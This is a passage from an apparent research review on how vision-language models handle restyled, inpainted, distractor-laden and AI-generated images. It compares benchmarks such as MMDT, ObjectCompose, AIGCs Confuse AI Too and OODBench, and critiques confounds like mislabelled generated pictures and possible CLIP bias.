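The most useful experiment on style is in *MMDT*, a broad benchmark of safety and reliability. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions, to restyle photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The instruction was "Make this image in xx style", where xx was Van Gogh, oil painting or watercolour. InstructPix2Pix works from the photograph itself rather than an edge map, so it can keep more of the original colour and detail than ControlNet.

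Photographs damaged with zoom blur, Gaussian noise and pixelation, all at medium severity, were also used for comparison. The questions covered four tasks: recognising objects, counting them, judging their positions and naming attributes such as colour.

Xu and colleagues describe a pool of 2,000 questions per task. (Every score they report on the unscreened questions is a multiple of a quarter of a point, which suggests they ran 400 per task.) They put these questions to three open models, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, and looked for ones that the models answered correctly on the original photograph but wrongly on the altered one. They chose 960 of these, 240 per task, for the final test.

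On the final test, GPT-4o's average accuracy fell 9.8 percentage points, from about 61.5% to 51.7%. The "16%" drop in the paper's summary is the same loss in relative terms. GPT-4o lost an average of 7.7 points on the three styles and 11.9 on the three kinds of damage. The table breaks the losses down further, in percentage points averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Questions | Van Gogh | Oil painting | Watercolour | Noise | Zoom blur | Pixelation |
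|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | screened | 11.8 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4V | screened | 16.9 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 28.1 | 15.0 |
| LLaVA | unscreened | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| InstructBLIP | unscreened | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Qwen-VL | unscreened | 6.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 7.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that models handle new styles better than damaged images. That is true on average, but mainly because zoom blur and pixelation are so harmful. Noise reduced all five models' performance less than the Van Gogh style did. This fits the 2023 results, where noise harmed GPT-4V's performance much less than restyling did.

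Screening makes the losses in the first two rows larger than they would be on ordinary questions. The LLaVA model in the final test lost 10.1 points on the three styles, while the LLaVA model used for screening had lost an average of only 2.4 points before the selection. On unscreened questions, these older models lost between 0.2 and 6.4 points when the painting style changed.

Watercolour also works as a rough control for synthetic origin. All three styles went through the same editor, so if its traces alone lowered the models' performance, they should have done so on watercolours too. LLaVA's performance barely dropped on those. Unless the editor simply changed less when asked for a watercolour, most of LLaVA's loss on the Van Gogh pictures must come from something specific to that edit, such as heavier brushwork or small objects that disappeared under it.

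Naming objects, the task closest to the kettle test, was among the less affected tasks. GPT-4o's accuracy on it fell from 75.8% to 70.8% across the three styles, a difference of six questions in 120. On watercolours, it got one more question right than on the originals. Its counting accuracy fell from 45.2% to 29.3%. Xu and colleagues suggest that small objects become harder to recognise after the edit. However, if the edit painted over one of five birds, "four" would be the correct count but would be marked wrong.

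### New backgrounds around the same object

To test the effect of the surroundings, a researcher can keep the object's pixels and replace everything else. Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, did this with ImageNet photographs. A segmentation model outlines the object, given its class name, and a captioning model, BLIP-2, describes the scene. Stable Diffusion 2 then fills in the area outside the outline, which is called inpainting, following a text prompt. The prompt decides what kind of background appears:

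- The class-label version uses "A picture of a" followed by the name of the object.
- The caption version uses BLIP-2's description of the original photograph, so the new background should resemble the old one.
- The colour and texture versions ask for backgrounds such as "red" or "distorted textures".

There is also an adversarial version, in which the background is tuned to cause errors. It starts from the caption and adjusts both the numerical form of the prompt and the partly denoised latent over 30 rounds. Each round tries to increase

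L = −log p(y | x′)

where x′ is the edited image, y the correct class and p the probability that a ResNet-50 classifier gives to that class. The less likely ResNet-50 finds the right answer, the larger L becomes.

Malik and colleagues began with 30,000 photographs that a group of seven ImageNet classifiers mostly got right, removed those without a clear border between object and background, and kept 5,505 with very accurate outlines. The table gives average accuracy on a subset of 1,000. The colour and texture figures come from whichever of several prompts reduced accuracy most. EVA-CLIP is a family of later models that builds on CLIP's design and trains more stably at large scale.

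| Background | CLIP, 7 models | EVA-CLIP, 7 models | ImageNet classifiers, 7 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.4% | 91.7% | 97.7% |
| Class label | 81.6% | 91.7% | 94.7% |
| Caption | 71.5% | 84.0% | 91.1% |
| Colour | 59.1% | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Texture | 58.9% | 80.1% | 81.6% |
| Adversarial | 32.9% | 64.2% | 21.7% |

CLIP lost about 6 points when the new background matched the description of the old one, and about 18 when it had strange colours or textures. The object was the same in every version, so a model that used only the object would have lost nothing. These results are good evidence that CLIP also uses the background, which restyling often changes too.

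The adversarial backgrounds transferred surprisingly well from ResNet-50 to CLIP, but they represent a worst case, because ControlNet doesn't search for backgrounds that make an object hard to recognize.

Keeping the object's pixels does not quite guarantee that the object stays the same, because inpainting models can extend it beyond its outline, as they did with the bench that became a bed. Malik and colleagues checked for this kind of problem in LANCE, an older method that edits captions and redraws the whole picture. They blanked out the background in both the original and the edited images and tested the classifiers again. Accuracy was still much lower on LANCE's images, so LANCE had damaged the objects themselves. The same check would work on ControlNet images, although restyling is supposed to change how the object looks.

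The only text-generating model Malik and colleagues tested was BLIP-2. They used a CLIP-based score to measure the similarity between its captions for the original and edited images. The score was 0.84 for caption-based backgrounds, 0.66 for colour backgrounds and 0.62 for adversarial ones. These scores are a poor measure of errors, because an accurate caption should change if, for example, the lawn behind a dog turns bright red.

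### The surroundings without the object

The reverse edit removes the kettle and leaves the stove. Mohammad and Younis (2026) used this edit in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* to measure how much open vision-language models rely on scene context. They erased an object from a photograph by inpainting, kept the things that usually appear with it, and asked the models whether the erased object was there. The correct answer is "no", even though the rest of the scene suggests the object is present.

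An error on such an image could also come from the edit, or from a habit of saying "yes". Mohammad and Younis therefore asked a second question about the same edited image, concerning an absent object that has nothing to do with the scene. A model's reliance on context is

R = P(error on the erased object) − P(error on the unrelated object)

Suppose a model reports a keyboard in 40% of desk pictures with the keyboard removed, and a giraffe in 5% of the same pictures. Its reliance is the difference, 35 points. Subtracting cancels out any general tendency to say "yes" and any general confusion caused by inpainting, since these affect both questions.

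This is a cleaner design than most tests with edited images. Mohammad and Younis also tried placebo edits on two models, and these changed the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. Across 18 models, reliance measured this way predicted which models would report objects that weren't there in unedited COCO photographs, even after accounting for each model's tendency to answer "yes".

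Mohammad and Younis ranked the 18 models by their errors on randomly chosen objects and again by how often they invented objects that the scene suggested. The two rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.15), so general accuracy did not capture how strongly a model relied on context. In a restyling test, strong reliance on context can help or hurt. It helps when a kettle is hard to make out but the stove is still there. It can even earn a model a point for wrongly reporting a kettle that restyling has removed, if the old label still lists it. Context no longer helps when restyling changes the rest of the kitchen too.

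### Extra objects

ControlNet can also add things to a picture, and GPT-4V's answer of "push pin" for a marker showed how such additions might affect a model's answers. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested added content on its own. They took images with questions from mathematics and general-knowledge tests, had GPT-5.5 write an instruction for adding something true but irrelevant, and had the image generator GPT-Image2 carry it out. People then checked that the addition left the correct answer unchanged, and 506 of the 800 initial questions remained.

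| Model | Original | With distraction | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |

The newer models lost less, but reasoning at length before answering did not protect them. Five reasoning models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost between 8.1 and 12.8 points, more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself. When Sun and colleagues damaged images with ordinary corruptions instead, the reasoning versions behaved much like the models they came from. In the written reasoning behind wrong answers, the models often treated the added material as evidence, which may explain why the distractions had a different effect.

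Qwen3-VL-8B lost only 1.2 points, about six of 506 questions, on pictures edited with GPT-Image2. That loss includes any harm from the traces GPT-Image2 leaves as well as from the added distraction, so neither effect can have been large for this model unless the edit also made some questions easier. The result may not carry over to images restyled with ControlNet, because the test pictures are more often charts, diagrams and exam questions than everyday objects, and the edits were meant to leave everything but the addition unchanged.

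### Generated copies of ordinary photographs

A more direct test of synthetic origin compares a photograph with a generated picture that shows the same things in the same photographic style. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, made such pairs for two sets of questions about invented objects, POPE and AMBER. ("AIGC" stands for AI-generated content.)

GPT-4V described each photograph, and GPT-3.5 corrected and shortened the description using human annotations. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then generated several pictures of the scene from different seeds. Gao and colleagues used a segmentation tool to reject pictures with missing or extra objects. From the rest, they chose pictures close to the photograph according to DreamSim, a similarity measure designed to match human judgement, and close to the annotations according to CLIP.

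When models described the pictures from AMBER, some of the objects they named were not there. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of such objects rose from 7.2% on photographs to 12.1% on generated pictures. For Qwen-VL it rose from 6.8% to 10.0%, and for mPLUG-Owl it hardly changed, from 22.1% to 22.2%. Most models also mentioned fewer of the objects that were supposed to be in the generated pictures. For LLaVA-1.5, the share mentioned fell from 50.8% to 43.6%. The pattern held for short and long descriptions and for different amounts of randomness in the models' output.

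The yes/no questions in POPE give a different picture. Half of them ask about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent. If A is a model's accuracy and Y the share of questions it answers with "yes", then

share of present objects confirmed = A + Y − 0.5

share of absent objects wrongly confirmed = Y − A + 0.5

Gao and colleagues report A and Y, so both shares can be calculated. The table shows them for the questions about randomly chosen objects.

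| Model | Images | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | photographs | 90.0% | 51.2% | 91.2% | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | generated | 84.4% | 45.2% | 79.5% | 10.8% |
| Qwen-VL | photographs | 86.1% | 38.1% | 74.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-VL | generated | 78.4% | 31.1% | 59.5% | 2.7% |

On these questions, the models failed to confirm more of the objects that should have been in the generated pictures, but did not invent noticeably more objects. Qwen-VL's accuracy on AMBER's questions about whether an object exists even rose from 82.5% to 87.4%, because the correct answer to all of them is "no" and the model had become more inclined to say it.

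Labels that don't match the generated images could produce all of these results. If Stable Diffusion left out a fork, a model that correctly answers "no" when asked about it is marked wrong, and if it added a cup that isn't in the annotations, a model that correctly mentions the cup is counted as inventing it. Gao and colleagues designed their filters to prevent this, but these automatic filters are most likely to miss errors involving small or half-hidden objects. Having a person label the objects in a few hundred of the generated images would show how much of the difference remains when the labels are correct.

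Gao and colleagues look for the cause in the part of the model that converts image features into input for the language model. They measured the distance between a photograph and its generated copy after this step. The distance was greater in a version of MiniGPT-4 with a Q-Former, a module that condenses the image into a small set of vectors, than in a version without one. The difference in invented objects was also larger with the Q-Former. Among LLaVA models, the difference between photographs and generated pictures was 6.41 for the one with a single connecting layer and 4.35 for the one with several.

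That explanation is possible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the connector. The two versions of MiniGPT-4 also use different language models, Vicuna and LLaMA 2, and so do the two versions of LLaVA. Testing the explanation properly would require changing only the connector and training the rest in the same way.

A researcher can separate style from synthetic origin in a ControlNet test by generating two pictures from the same edge map and seed, one with the prompt "a photograph of a kettle on a stove" and one with "a watercolour painting of a kettle on a stove". Suppose a model names the object in 85% of the original photographs, 82% of the generated photographs and 76% of the watercolours. About 3 points of the loss would then come from redrawing the picture and another 6 from the style. Han and colleagues had no generated-photograph condition, so their 13-point drop for GPT-4V on Office-Home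 can't be divided this way.

### Whether generated images favour CLIP

Stable Diffusion encodes the prompt with a text encoder from the CLIP family. An image generated from the prompt "kettle" may therefore match CLIP's caption "a photo of a kettle" unusually well. CLIP-based models would then do better on generated images than their general ability would suggest.

Several results fit this idea. CLIP lost less than any other model on restyled Office-Home, and it did better on ImageNet-D's unselected generated pictures than on real photographs. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which image search systems, which rely on similar matching, ranked AI-generated content higher. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, CLIP gained 4.2 points when the background prompt named the object, while the ImageNet classifiers lost 3.0. They suggest that the shared text encoder may be the reason but do not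 test this.

The reported accuracies also fit another explanation, that CLIP gained because it had more room to improve. The classifiers started at 97.7%, on photographs chosen because those same seven classifiers tended to get them right, so their scores could fall much further than they could rise. Among the CLIP models, the gains were generally largest where the starting accuracy was lowest. The ResNet-50 version rose from 70.7% to 76.6%, while ViT-L/14 rose only from 87.8% to 88.8%. EVA-CLIP, which should share much of any advantage CLIP has, started at 91.7% and did not gain. A prompt that names the object may produce a more typical background, or a second dog behind the first, and that would help any model that had been unsure.

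Stable Diffusion 2 also uses a different encoder from the CLIP models in the table. Its encoder is OpenCLIP, a separately trained reconstruction of CLIP, while the models in the table are OpenAI's originals. A preference would have to carry over from one encoder to the other, which is plausible because they were trained similarly.

A direct test would give the same prompts and outlines to two generators, one with a CLIP text encoder and one with a text encoder never trained on images. It would then compare CLIP with classifiers that start from about the same accuracy. A larger lead for CLIP on the first generator's pictures would be evidence of a bias. The two generators should otherwise be as alike as possible, since a better generator draws clearer objects, which are easier for every classifier to recognize.

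Filtering images with CLIP, as Gao and colleagues did in one step, can also favour CLIP-based models, even if the generator does not. For restyled images, this risk is greatest when comparing CLIP with another kind of model, and matters less when comparing the same model's results before and after two different edits from one generator.

### Unusual photographs

Testing models on real photographs avoids the effect of synthetic origin. Lin and colleagues built OODBench from existing, unaltered pictures in COCO, LVIS and two street-scene datasets for self-driving cars. They looked for objects in these pictures that match the picture as a whole poorly, such as a small item at the edge of a scene or a familiar thing in an unusual form.

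They found these objects with CLIP and BLIP-2. An image-object pair counts as unusual for one of these models if the model scores the object below 0.05 or ranks a different object above it. The easier set contains pairs that only one model flagged, and the harder set contains pairs that both flagged. Each pair comes with two questions, whether the image contains the object and whether it does not, so guessing scores 50%.

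| Model | Ordinary pairs | Flagged by one | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

GPT-4o lost almost 27 points on the harder set, whose images were neither restyled nor generated. This was twice what GPT-4V lost on restyled Office-Home. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's score on the harder set from 63.5% to 73.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's score on the ordinary pairs from 92.0% to 78.1%.

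As with ImageNet-D, an unknown part of these losses comes from how the pairs were selected, because the harder set contains only pairs that two related models had already struggled with. Replacing those models, CLIP and BLIP-2, with two others changed the scores by only a few points, so the result does not depend on that choice. But all four models match images with text in broadly the same way and probably struggle with the same objects.

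Whether OODBench measures a distribution shift is also debatable. Lin and colleagues checked the training data of open models and found very little overlap with pairs selected by the same rules. For closed models, they treat the drop in accuracy as evidence of a shift. This evidence is weak because a pedestrian 15 pixels tall is hard to see however many such pedestrians a model trained on. Recognizing a large, central kettle in a restyled picture is a different problem, and a model could easily be good at only one of the two.

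### Tests of current models

The nearest recent relative of the ControlNet test appeared in November 2026. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, generate new pictures that are harder than the originals but still plausible. Each round has several steps:

1. GPT-6 Luna adds something to a caption: another object, a descriptive detail or a new setting.
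2. A language model scores how natural the caption sounds, and a filter drops the odd ones.
3. The generator SDXL draws each remaining caption.
4. An object detector, OWL-ViT, rejects pictures in which it can't find the labelled object.
5. A screening model answers the question, and the picture on which it does worst becomes the starting point for the next round.

After three rounds, a dragonfly might sit on a porcelain teacup in front of a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny planets. For questions about images, Sivakumar and colleagues used Gemma-4 12B as the screening model and drew on two standard question sets, with 6,122 items from VQAv2 and 17,675 from GQA. They then tested eight recent models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, InternVL, Muse, Phi and MiniCPM families. Accuracy fell by about 23% on average and by up to 41%.

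Current models still make many more mistakes on generated pictures selected for difficulty. It is hard to say how much of that comes from the content, because the method keeps the worst picture in every round. This tends to collect pictures with wrong labels, and no person removes them. OWL-ViT is also built on CLIP, so the pictures that pass its check may suit CLIP-based models.

Sivakumar and colleagues told GPT-6 Luna not to change the picture's style, reasoning that older benchmarks already cover sketches and cartoons. Their results therefore concern new objects, details and settings, and do not cover changes in style. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 ControlNet test on models from 2025 or 2026. GPT-4o was the newest OpenAI model tested in the experiments that did change the style of whole photographs.
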